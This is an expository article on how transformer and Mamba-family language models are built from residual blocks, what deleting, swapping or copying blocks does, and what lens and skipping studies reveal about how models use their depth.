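# Block-level modularity and editing in transformers and state space models

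## How transformers and state space models are stacked from blocks

A large language model estimates the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Most are decoder-only transformers, in which every position in the text can draw on earlier positions through attention, an operation that compares positions with one another. Selective state space models, a smaller family whose main example is Mamba, don't use attention and instead carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. Models in both families are stacks of a few dozen blocks, each with the same arrangement of operations but its own learned weights. Many papers call these blocks "layers".

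The residual stream connects the blocks. It holds one vector for each token position, and every block reads these vectors and adds a vector of the same length to each. Because all blocks have inputs and outputs of the same size, a researcher can skip a block in a trained model, swap two blocks, replace one block's weights with another's, run a block twice, or insert a block from a different model, and the program will still run. Whether the edited model still predicts text well has to be tested, and such experiments have become a common way to study how computation is distributed across the blocks of trained models.

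"Modular" can mean three easily confused things. Blocks may have the same shape, so that one fits in another's place. They may use compatible representations, so that a block gets usable input even from an unfamiliar neighbour. Or they may do separable jobs, so that removing a block takes away one ability without affecting the others. A designer can guarantee matching shapes before training, but compatible representations and separable jobs depend on the trained weights.

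### From a token to a prediction

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens and maps each one to an integer. The integer selects a row of the embedding table, a matrix with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. In the plain 1B dense transformer whose dimensions appear on the card for IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-1B-Base* (2025), each row has 2,048 numbers. That row is the first content of the residual stream at the token's position, so the stream at "is" starts with the identity of that word and no information about France.

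The vector now passes through 40 blocks, each of which computes an update from the stream and adds it back. After the last block, the vector at "is" has to contain enough information about the earlier words to favour "Paris". A final normalization rescales the vector, and an output matrix converts it into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

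All positions go through the stack in the same way, and none can use information from a later one. In this field, "causal" refers to this restriction, which lets training score a prediction at every position of a document at once.

The input and output ends of the stack vary slightly between models. Granite reuses its embedding table as the output matrix, while the diagram in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture* shows a separate output matrix for the model's vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. The smallest complete model of this type has one block. In *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a binary token goes through an embedding, one Mamba layer, one feed-forward network and a linear map to the logits.

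### The transformer block

A transformer block has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Write x for the stream as it enters the block, with one row per position. In the usual "pre-normalization" arrangement the block computes

```
a  = x + Attention(Norm(x))
x' = a + MLP(Norm(a))
```

and x' goes on to the next block. The block's contribution is x' − x, the sum of what the two sublayers added. Each has its own normalization, usually RMSNorm, which divides a position's vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies every entry by a learned gain. The normalization acts only on the copy that the sublayer reads. The stream itself goes to the addition unscaled.

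Attention is the token mixer, the part that moves information between positions. Three linear projections give each position a query, a key and a value. In the notation of Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the output is

```
Y = softmax(Q K^T) V
```

The query at the position of "is" forms a dot product with the key of every position up to and including its own. Implementations divide these scores by the square root of the key length and mask out later positions. The softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. This can carry information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model needs it. The Granite model runs 16 attention heads in parallel, each with 128 numbers, and an output projection mixes their outputs back into 2,048 numbers. Because attention compares every pair of positions, the computation needed for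 training grows with the square of the text's length. During generation, the program must cache all past keys and values.

The MLP works on each position separately. In the common SwiGLU form it is

```
MLP(u) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate u) ⊙ (W_up u) )
```

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and SiLU(v) = v · sigmoid(v), a smooth curve that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs. Two matrices widen the vector, one result scales the other, and a third matrix brings the product back to the width of the stream.

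The weights of one block can be counted from the dimensions on IBM's model card. The 16 query heads share 4 key and value heads, each 128 wide, so the key and value matrices are only 4 × 128 = 512 columns wide. The MLP's inner width is 4,096.

| Part of the block | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query projection | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,194,304 |
| Key projection | 2,048 × 512 | 1,048,576 |
| Value projection | 2,048 × 512 | 1,048,576 |
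| Attention output projection | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,194,304 |
| MLP (gate, up, down) | 3 × 2,048 × 4,096 | 25,165,824 |
| Two sets of normalization gains | 2 × 2,048 | 4,096 |
| One block | | 35,655,680 |

Forty such blocks hold about 1.43 billion parameters. The model card lists 1.6 billion in total, and the embedding table accounts for the rest. Each block holds a little over 2% of the model's parameters, and about 70% of those are in the MLP. By an older rule of thumb, a block has 12D² parameters for a stream of width D, with 4D² in attention and 8D² in an MLP four times as wide as the stream. A Granite block has 8.5D² because its keys, values and MLP are narrower than the rule assumes.

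### The state space recurrence

A state space model moves information between positions by updating a state. For a single channel, with one input number x_t at position t,

```
h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t
```

Here h_t is the recurrent state, a short list of N numbers. A_t sets how much of the old state survives, and B_t how the new input enters it. A second equation gives the output y_t as a sum of the state's numbers, weighted by C_t:

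```
y_t = C_t^T h_t
```

In earlier state space models, A, B and C were constants. A recurrence with constant coefficients is equivalent to a convolution, which runs fast in training, but it also applies the same update rule to every token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a model that is called "selective" because it computes B_t, C_t and a step size Δ_t from the current input. The step size comes from the continuous-time equation h'(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), from which these models are derived, and can be thought of as the length of time the system spends on token t. The matrix A stays a learned constant in Mamba, but the old state is multiplied by exp(Δ_t A), with A negative, so this factor varies with Δ_t. A large step erases most of the old state and weights the current token heavily, while a small step leaves the state nearly unchanged.

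Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case (one state number, A = −1, B = 1) the recurrence turns into the gate of a classical recurrent network:

```
g_t = sigmoid(linear function of x_t)
h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t
```

Suppose the state is 5 and the input is 1. With g_t = 0.9, the new state is 1.4, so the input has mostly replaced the old state. With g_t = 0.01, the new state is 4.96, so a filler word such as "um" can leave the state almost unchanged.

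Selective copying, a synthetic task that isolates the effect of selection, requires a model to reproduce certain tokens that lie at random distances among irrelevant ones. Gu and Dao measured 56.4% accuracy for a Mamba block with the older constant recurrence and 99.8% with the selective recurrence. Without the multiplicative gate, accuracy was 18.3% with the constant recurrence and 97.0% with the selective one. The task suits the mechanism, but the comparison is clean and shows that most of the gain comes from the recurrence and little from the gate.

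Because the coefficients change at every step, the model can no longer be computed as a fast convolution. To recover speed, Gu and Dao had to write a GPU routine that runs the recurrence as a parallel scan and keeps the large intermediate states in fast on-chip memory.

### The Mamba block

A Mamba block has other operations before and after its recurrence. Let r be the stream entering the block and D its width. The operations below follow Dao and Gu's summary of the original block, and the sizes are those of the Mamba layers in *SAMBA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

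1. **Input projection.** After normalization, two matrices map the vector from D to 2D numbers each. One result, x, feeds the recurrence; the other, z, is the gate.
2. **Short causal convolution.** In each channel of x, a learned weighted sum of the current value and the three before it takes the value's place, and a SiLU follows. This gives the block a small window onto the most recent tokens.
3. **Input-dependent coefficients.** Linear maps of the convolved signal yield B_t and C_t, with 16 numbers each, and a step size for every channel. The step size goes through a narrow bottleneck and then a softplus function, which keeps it positive.
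4. **Recurrence.** Each of the 2D channels updates its own 16 state numbers. All channels use the same B_t and C_t. A direct path adds a learned multiple of the channel's input to its output.
5. **Gating.** The block multiplies the output entry by entry with SiLU(z).
6. **Output projection and residual addition.** A last matrix brings the 2D numbers back to D, and the block adds them to r.

In symbols:

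```
u       = Norm(r)
x, z    = u W_x, u W_z
x_c     = SiLU(conv(x))
Δ, B, C = projections of x_c
y       = SSM(x_c; A, B, C, Δ)
r'      = r + (y ⊙ SiLU(z)) W_out
```

For a stream of width 2,048, the recurrent state of one Mamba block has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, however long the text is. An attention block of the Granite model adds 1,024 numbers to its cache for every token (four keys and four values of 128 numbers each), so its cache becomes larger than the Mamba block's state at the 65th token and keeps growing.

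The original Mamba model can work without MLP sublayers because its block already contains the structure of a gated MLP. Without the convolution and the recurrence, the block would be a SwiGLU network, in which two projections widen the input, one result passes through a SiLU and is multiplied entrywise with the other, and a third projection restores the original width. Gu and Dao deliberately merged the token mixer and the gated MLP into this one block, and the model stacks identical copies of it.

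The three large projections of a Mamba block hold 6D² parameters, half the 12D² of a standard transformer block, so Mamba models have about twice as many blocks as transformers of the same size. Muñoz, Yuan and Jain (2025) report 64 blocks for Mamba-2.8B in *Mamba-Shedder*. Removing one block from a Mamba model therefore removes fewer parameters than removing one from a transformer of the same size.

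Later designers have often put the separate MLP back, but the evidence on whether a pure recurrent model needs it is mixed. Ren and colleagues trained a pure Mamba model and one that alternates Mamba with MLPs, each with just under 2 billion parameters, on the same 230 billion tokens. The pure model averaged 52.3 over fifteen benchmarks and the alternating one 51.4. The alternating model did about as well on common-sense questions but scored lower on mathematics (27.5 against 32.1 on the GSM8K word problems) and reading comprehension. With only one training run per design, an average gap of about one point is inconclusive, but the results make it hard to argue that a Mamba stack is incomplete without MLPs.

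Layer counts depend on what is counted as a layer. Ren and colleagues count every Mamba, attention and MLP unit as a layer, so their 48-layer Samba model has 24 blocks if a block is a token mixer together with the MLP that follows it.

### Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu introduced in 2024, simplifies the recurrence to suit the hardware. In the original each state number in each channel decays at its own rate. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, and gives each head a single decay factor a_t per token. With that restriction the whole recurrence can also take the form of a matrix product over all positions:

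```
Y = (L ⊙ C B^T) X,   L_ij = a_i · a_{i-1} · … · a_{j+1}  for i ≥ j, otherwise 0
```

If queries, keys and values replace C, B and X, this is causal attention without the softmax and with a mask L that discounts earlier positions by the accumulated decay. GPUs are built for matrix products, and Dao and Gu report that their algorithm runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan and permits states at least eight times as large, with some loss of expressive power.

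Mamba-2 also changes the parts of the block surrounding the recurrence. It computes the coefficients Δ, B and C directly from the block's input, in parallel with x and z, whereas Mamba derived them from the convolved signal. When several GPUs share a block, this reduces the number of synchronizations per block from two to one. An extra normalization just before the output projection fixed instabilities that had appeared in larger models.

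In March 2026 Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, revised the recurrence again. They point out that the released code for Mamba and Mamba-2 computes

```
h_t = exp(Δ_t A_t) h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t
```

which is a cruder approximation to the continuous equation than the one in the original Mamba paper. Mamba-3 adds a term for the previous input, B_{t-1} x_{t-1}, and with it (and some learned biases on B and C) the short convolution becomes unnecessary. The state also becomes complex-valued. A decay factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink what is in memory, whereas a complex factor can rotate it, and rotation helps with problems such as parity, where each 1 in a string of bits has to flip the answer. Mamba-2 did no better than guessing on parity; Mamba-3 solved it.

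Lahoti and colleagues stack Mamba-3 conventionally, alternating it with SwiGLU MLPs and normalizing before each, as in a Llama-style transformer with Mamba-3 in place of attention. Across three generations of recurrence, the blocks have kept the same interface: each reads a vector of width D at every position and adds a vector of width D to it.

### What the blocks share and where they differ

In a uniform stack, block number l does the following to the stream x_l:

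```
x_{l+1} = x_l + f(x_l; θ_l)
```

The function f applies the same operations in the same order, on matrices of the same dimensions, at every depth. In code, it is usually one class that a loop instantiates once per block. The learned weights θ_l, including the normalization gains, differ between blocks, and each block has its own key-value cache or recurrent state while the model runs. The formula for f does not contain l, so a block has no built-in information about its place in the stack. Any specialization by depth comes from weights learned in training.

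Skipping a block or swapping two requires only that every block reads and adds vectors of width D. Copying one block's weights into another also requires their matrices to have the same shapes. A uniform stack permits all three edits, but many current models are no longer uniform.

### Models that repeat a pattern

Several recent models repeat a group of blocks that differ from one another. Most are hybrids, which combine softmax attention with state space or linear-attention mixers. They do this largely because attention retrieves exact details from far back in a text, while a fixed-size state takes fewer resources to run. The layouts below come from model cards by IBM and Qwen (Alibaba's model team), *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), work by Muñoz and colleagues, and *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*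 (Dial, 2026).

| Model | Blocks | Layout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | Three Gated DeltaNet blocks, then one attention block, eight times over | Qwen |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 40 | 36 Mamba-2 blocks and 4 attention blocks | IBM |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 36 | Attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every block | Borobia and colleagues |
| Zamba2-2.7B | 54 | 45 plain Mamba-2 blocks, 9 that combine Mamba-2 with a shared transformer block | Muñoz and colleagues |
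| Marin 535B | 48 | Local and global attention blocks, three to one | Dial |

Three quarters of Qwen3.5's blocks use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, as their mixer. It stores associations between keys and values in a fixed-size matrix, whereas softmax attention keeps a growing list of both. At each token, an input-dependent gate scales down the matrix's old contents. The update then moves the value stored under the current key towards the new value, instead of adding the new value to it as plain linear attention does.

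Qwen uses the three-to-one group throughout the family and changes only the number of repetitions, from eight in the 9B model to ten in the 35B model and fifteen in the 397B model. The later Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still has 30 Gated DeltaNet blocks and 10 attention blocks. IBM instead keeps the same block counts across three model sizes. The card for its *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny* lists 4 attention and 36 Mamba-2 blocks for each of the Micro, Tiny and Small hybrids. Lahoti and colleagues used a five-to-one ratio for their Mamba-3 hybrids. Labs have not agreed on a ratio, and according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, every major Chinese lab has its own approach to attention.

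For editing blocks, the details of these layouts matter more than the ratios. In Qwen3.5 or Granite-4.0-H, an attention block can swap positions with a recurrent block because the inputs and outputs of both match the residual stream's width. However, neither block can use the other's weights, because their internal matrices have different shapes and roles.

Falcon-H1 raises a different difficulty. Its two mixers read the same input and the block adds both outputs,

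```
h_{l+1} = h_l + f_attn(h_l) + f_ssm(h_l)
```

in Borobia and colleagues' simplified notation, which leaves out the MLP. A researcher can switch off one mixer and keep the other, but there is no such thing as an "attention block" to take out. In Qwen3.5, by contrast, skipping an attention block removes its MLP too. An experiment that "removes attention" is therefore not the same experiment in the two models.

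Zamba2 is an exception to the rule that every block has its own weights. It reuses two transformer blocks, A and B, at nine positions in the stack, in the order A, B, A, B and so on. Small trainable corrections to the MLPs let each use differ somewhat. Overwriting A's weights therefore changes the model at several depths at once.

Marin 535B, an open model that finished pretraining on November 5, 2026, has no recurrent blocks, but its blocks still differ from one another. Three quarters are local, attending only to a window of 2,048 tokens, and the rest are global, attending to the whole text. The model's stream is 6,144 wide, with 48 query heads of 128 dimensions each. According to Dial's figures, four query heads share a key-value head in a local block and eight do in a global one, so a local block has 12 key-value heads and a global block has 6. Weights from one block may therefore not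 fit another, even though both use softmax attention. The feed-forward part is a mixture of experts. A router sends each token through 8 of 384 small networks, and two more process every token, so two tokens can use largely different weights in the same block.

Marin, a transformer, also applies short convolutions of width 4 to the keys, the attention output and the MLP output. Its MLP sublayers therefore combine information from neighboring positions, whereas those in a standard transformer process each position separately. Mamba-3 dropped the short convolution in the same year that Marin used it.

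### Measuring what an edit does

Perplexity is the most common measure of how much worse a model becomes after researchers change a block. The loss for each token in a test text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Lower is better, and a model that spread its probability evenly over k tokens would have a perplexity of k. Borobia and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.03 for the unedited Qwen3.5-0.8B on the WikiText-2 corpus, which is a perplexity of 7.6.

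KL divergence compares the edited model with the original instead of with the text. If the original gives token i the probability P_i and the edited model gives it Q_i, then

```
KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)
```

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that after "My favourite city in France is" the original model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to Paris, 0.25 to Lyon and 0.25 to Nice, and an edit changes these to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. If the next word in the text is "Nice", which has probability 0.25 in both models, both have a loss of 1.386 and a perplexity of 4 on that token, so perplexity shows no effect from the edit. The KL divergence is 0.5 ln 2 − 0.25 ln 2 ≈ 0.17, because the edit changed the probabilities of Paris and Lyon. If the next word had been "Paris", perplexity would have risen from 2 to 4 and the KL divergence would still have been 0.17.

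Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Gu and Dao compare their models' perplexities only with those of models that use the same tokenizer and training data. Borobia and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.6 for Falcon-H1-0.5B on the same corpus, but this does not show that it is a better model than Qwen3.5-0.8B, because the two use different vocabularies. Perplexities can be compared within a single model before and after an edit, and a rise of 0.1 in average loss always multiplies perplexity by about 1.105.

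## What follows from each block adding to a shared stream

Applying the update x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l) from the embedding x_0 through L blocks gives the final stream as a sum:

```
x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_{L-1}(x_{L-1})
```

In a 40-block model, the vector that reaches the final normalization is the embedding plus 40 contributions, all with a weight of 1. Xie, Wei and colleagues point out in *mHC* (2025) that the stream at any depth is likewise the stream at any earlier depth, unaltered, plus whatever the blocks in between have added.

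The blocks depend on one another even though their contributions are summed. Block 1 reads x_1, which contains block 0's contribution, so a change in block 0 alters what block 1 adds, and block 2 then reads both changes. Subtracting one block's contribution from the final stream measures that block's direct effect, with the other 39 contributions held fixed. Deleting the block also changes the input to every later block, which may change what those blocks add.

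### The first-order cost of an edit

Let x be the stream that enters two neighbouring blocks, f and then g. Their joint output is x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). If f adds only a little, g responds to the addition almost linearly:

```
g(x + f) ≈ g + J_g f
```

J_g is the Jacobian of g, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one component of g's contribution changes with one component of the stream. With every term evaluated at x, the edits compare as follows.

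| Edit | Output | Original minus edited |
|---|---|---|
| None | x + f + g + J_g f | 0 |
| Delete f | x + g | f + J_g f |
| Interchange f and g | x + f + g + J_f g | J_g f − J_f g |
| Replace g with f | x + 2f + J_f f | g − f + J_g f − J_f f |

Deleting f removes its whole contribution and g's response to it. Swapping f and g keeps both contributions and changes only how one block responds to the other. Replacing g with f removes g's contribution and counts f's twice.

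Suppose the stream has two numbers and starts at (1, 1). Block f adds 0.2 times the second number to the first, and block g adds 0.2 times the first number to the second. Running f gives (1.2, 1). Running g then adds 0.24 to the second number, which gives (1.2, 1.24).

| Edit | Final stream | Distance from (1.2, 1.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange f and g | (1.24, 1.2) | 0.06 |
| Delete f | (1, 1.2) | 0.20 |
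| Replace g with f | (1.4, 1) | 0.31 |

The formulas are exact here because both blocks are linear. If the factor is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the distances become 0.014, 0.10 and 0.15. Halving the contributions roughly halves the distances for deletion and replacement but cuts the distance for interchange to a quarter, because the interaction between two blocks is a product of two small quantities.

Real blocks follow this pattern only if their Jacobians are small enough. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) uses the same first-order analysis to explain why swapping two blocks of a trained transformer usually disturbs its output less than copying one over the other. It also estimates the norm of each block's Jacobian, which is the largest possible ratio of the change in the block's contribution to a small change in its input. The paper covers two 24-block transformers, GPT-2-Medium and Pythia-410M. In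 GPT-2-Medium, the average norm is 17.7 for the first block, falls from 1.8 in the second to about 0.75 in the 21st, and rises to 2.2 in the last. In Pythia-410M, the norm is 15 in the first block, about 1 in the middle, and 12 by the end. The linear approximation is therefore plausible for the middle of both stacks and doubtful at the ends.

A low interchange cost can have other causes. If f and g are nearly the same function, J_g f and J_f g are nearly equal and cancel, however large the Jacobians are. Garcia suggests that the two terms may also cancel for blocks that add quite different vectors. Swapping two such blocks would change the output little, but replacing one with a copy of the other would change it substantially.

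The distances in the example apply at the exit of the pair, before the later blocks run. The residual connection carries an error δ in the stream forward, and each later block, with Jacobian J, adds roughly J δ to it. In a model like Pythia-410M, which has large Jacobians near the end, a small early error can grow considerably before it reaches the logits.

### Many short paths

A signal can go through each block's function or around it, so a stack of n blocks contains 2^n paths from input to output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, used this count to explain why image classifiers with residual connections still work after a block is deleted. The deletion closes only half of the paths. A network without residual connections has a single path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

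Veit and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They trained a residual network with 54 blocks and an older-style network with 15 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Deleting any one layer of the older network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting a block made a noticeable difference only if it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. When they deleted or shuffled more blocks, the error rose smoothly, as it does when models are removed from an ensemble.

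Most paths in that network go through 19 to 35 blocks, but most of the gradient during training comes from shorter ones. Veit and colleagues sampled single paths and measured the gradient that reached the input through each one. It shrank exponentially with the number of blocks on the path, so nearly all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which limits training to paths about as short as these. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference within the noise.

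Short paths are also the most likely to remain after blocks are deleted. Removing d of n blocks leaves a fraction C(n−d, k) / C(n, k) of the paths that go through k blocks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n. Removing 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about 34% of the paths through 5 blocks, 1.5% of the paths through 17, and 0.035% of the paths through 27, the most common length.

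Strictly speaking, the output is not a sum over paths. The second block receives x_0 + f_0(x_0) as a single vector, and a nonlinear function of a sum does not split into one part for each term. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, put the idea on a firmer footing with a Taylor expansion. They multiply each contribution by a factor λ and prove that

```
x_L = x_0 + λ Σ_i f_i(x_0) + λ² Σ_{i<j} J_j f_i(x_0) + terms of order λ³
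```

In the first sum, every block acts on the embedding alone, so the order of the blocks doesn't affect it. Order first matters in the second sum, which has one term for each pair of blocks and contains the same interaction J_g f as the two-block case. A 40-block stack has 40 terms in the first sum and 780 in the second. Across all the sums, the number of terms grows at least as fast as 2^n, where n is the number of blocks.

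Dherin and Munn trace the need for normalization to this growth. As depth increases, so many terms add up that the output can explode. They found that networks with thousands of layers could train without normalization if each contribution was scaled by 1/n, though they lost some accuracy. Scaling by 1/√n instead recovered most or all of that accuracy. The expansion is less useful for describing a trained language model, because there λ is 1, the first block's contribution can be large, and block 30 never receives a raw embedding.

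### Gradual refinement

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) objected to the path account in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, arguing that the number of open paths does not explain why a block still works when removing its neighbour changes its input. If each block built a new level of representation from the previous one, removing a block would leave the next with input it could not use, no matter how many paths stayed open.

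Greff and colleagues proposed instead that consecutive blocks in a group estimate the same features, with each block improving the estimate. A block in such a group finds familiar features in its input even if a neighbour is missing, though the estimates are rougher. They express this as a condition on each feature. If A is the value being estimated and a_k is the feature's value after block k, then a_k − A should average zero over the data, so each block's contribution to the feature should also average zero.

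To test the condition, they ran 5,000 photographs through a trained 50-layer residual network whose blocks form four groups. In the first three groups, the average error stayed close to zero and its spread narrowed from block to block. In the fourth group, which has only three blocks, the estimates were below the final values. The narrowing spread is better evidence than the near-zero average, because blocks that write unrelated features can also have an average error of zero.

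The two accounts are compatible. Residual addition guarantees that a signal gets past a missing block, and shared features would explain why the next block can use it. In image networks, a change of width marks the boundary between groups of blocks. Transformers and Mamba models keep the same width throughout, so any boundary between levels of representation has to come from the learned weights, and researchers have to find it by measurement.

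### Reading the stream between blocks

If the blocks of a language model gradually refine a prediction, it should be possible to decode that prediction partway up the stack. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a simple way of doing this, the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the stream at an intermediate depth:

```
LogitLens(x_l) = Norm(x_l) W_out
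```

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the logit lens gives a full set of next-token probabilities after every block, so a researcher can look for the depth at which "Paris" becomes the most probable next token. Computing the probabilities after a given block is equivalent to deleting all the later blocks.

In GPT-2, the distributions decoded with the logit lens approach the final one fairly steadily. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the method unreliable in some other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top decoded token is often the input token, rather than a plausible next one, in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically gives some tokens too much probability. At most depths, its token frequencies averaged over a whole dataset differ from the model's own by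 a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the smallest and largest Pythia models compared, which have 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. Later blocks may add a vector that is far from zero on average, so that leaving them out shifts the result. The stream also represents information somewhat differently at different depths. In Pythia-12B, the correlations among the stream's coordinates drift steadily from layer to layer, and one early layer introduces two coordinates with enormous variance. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A_l and vector b_l at each depth:

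```
TunedLens(x_l) = LogitLens(A_l x_l + b_l)
```

The model stays frozen while A_l and b_l, together called a translator, are trained to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct next token, training does not reward the translator for working out answers that the model would miss. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell with depth. A lens can still pick up information that later blocks do not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the stream that most affected the lens and erased them from the running model. These directions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

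The most useful result for block editing is that a translator trained for one layer of Pythia-12B usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest rise in loss. The rise was smaller between layers whose coordinates had similar correlations (a rank correlation of −0.78). Neighbouring blocks therefore read and write nearly the same representation, while the representations of distant blocks are less alike. Translators trained on layers after the two high-variance coordinates appear did worse on earlier layers than translators trained on earlier layers did on later ones.

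The lenses depend only on residual addition and on normalization at each block's input, so they have no obvious need for attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV, a recurrent model based on linear attention. As in transformers, perplexity fell with every layer and the tuned lens beat the logit lens at each depth. Mamba's early layers mostly decoded to the input token, because Mamba uses one matrix for both embedding and output and the early stream still consists largely of the embedding.

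Paulo and colleagues also tested whether adding a vector to the stream can steer a recurrent model. They averaged the difference between the streams for answers that display a behaviour and answers that do not, then added a multiple of that average to the stream while the model ran. The largest shift in the probability of any of seven behaviours was about 0.15 in Mamba-2.8B and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. In both models, steering had the most effect at the middle layers. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also worked, but steering the stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because a change in the stream already alters the state.

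A lens decodes only the stream, so it does not directly show a Mamba block's recurrent state. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, work on transformers has not addressed questions such as how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes through state updates.

### Why late contributions shrink

Pre-normalization rescales each sublayer's input but not the stream itself, so at the start of training every sublayer's output has about the same length, while the stream keeps getting longer. If every contribution has length 1 and is at right angles to everything before it, the stream has length √k after k contributions. The fifth contribution is then half as long as the stream it joins, and the 65th is an eighth as long. Late blocks therefore have a harder time changing the stream's direction, and the next normalization passes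 on only that direction.

As the stream's norm grows, later blocks also respond less to earlier ones. Each block reads a normalized copy of the stream, so when the norm doubles, an addition of fixed size changes that copy half as much. Other things being equal, the block's Jacobian also halves, and so does the interaction J_g f, which makes the order of blocks matter.

Training can counteract both effects by enlarging the weights of late blocks. The rising Jacobian norms in Pythia-410M show that weights can more than make up for the growth of the stream. But most developers train with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. A late contribution also enters the final sum with a coefficient of 1, so a vector of a given length has the same direct effect on the logits whether block 5 or block 75 writes it, though block 5 can also influence 70 more blocks than block 75 can.

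### How Llama and Qwen use their depth

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measures these effects in trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, with supporting tests on other Llama models and Qwen 3. Most of the measurements use ten GSM8K word problems.

In one analysis of Llama, the length of each block's contribution divided by the length of the stream it joined stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few blocks. The fall was steepest for attention. Stream growth alone would produce a gradual decline, so the sudden drop must reflect something the model learned.

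The direction of the contributions changes at the same depth. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each block's contribution and the stream. A positive value means that the block strengthens what is already there, a negative value means that it partly erases it, and zero means that it writes something new. The value was near zero at the start, then mostly positive for a few blocks, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive at the middle. The measure is coarse because it gives a single value even to a block that erases one feature and writes another.

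To find out which blocks depend on which, they ran a prompt normally and recorded every contribution. They ran it again with block s skipped and computed how much the contribution of each later block l had changed, as a fraction of its original length:

```
‖c_l − c̄_l‖ / ‖c_l‖
```

Here c_l is the block's contribution in the normal run and c̄_l is its contribution in the edited run. Skipping a block in the first half changed much of what the later blocks contributed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later contributions, although it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early block did. So the late blocks matter for the prediction but hardly depend on one another.

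Csordás and colleagues also isolated each block's effect on later tokens by skipping the block only at positions up to some point in the text and measuring only the positions after it. Skipping blocks in the second half of the stack made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. The logit lens result is consistent with this, since the decoded distribution begins to approach the final one at about the depth where these effects fade. Together the results suggest that the first half of Llama gathers information from the context and the second half adjusts the probabilities for the next token.

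They also looked for signs that models use more of the stack on harder problems. They averaged block positions, weighted by each block's influence on later tokens, for each difficulty level of a mathematics benchmark and for questions that need different numbers of reasoning steps. With 20 examples per level, the average did not change with difficulty.

Csordás and colleagues also asked what a deeper model does with its extra blocks. They trained a linear map from every depth of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every depth of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's stream. The best matches were between points at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model. The researchers conclude that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more, smaller steps.

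The skipping results are stronger evidence than the linear maps, because a map's error depends mainly on the largest components of the stream. A deeper model could compute something new in a small component and leave the diagonal intact. The fixed use of depth does not seem to be built into the architecture. When the same researchers trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used later blocks, and the effect was stronger in a model that applies shared blocks repeatedly.

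Later researchers have reproduced the mid-depth change but disagree about what it means. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms the transition and reports that larger models repeat the same pattern over more blocks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removes blocks under several kinds of test and finds that shallow blocks matter most for scores based on the likelihood of given text, while middle and deep blocks are essential when the model has to reason or write an answer. The results can be reconciled because a small adjustment to the next token's probabilities barely changes an average loss but can change which token the model picks, and the rest of a long solution has to continue from that token.

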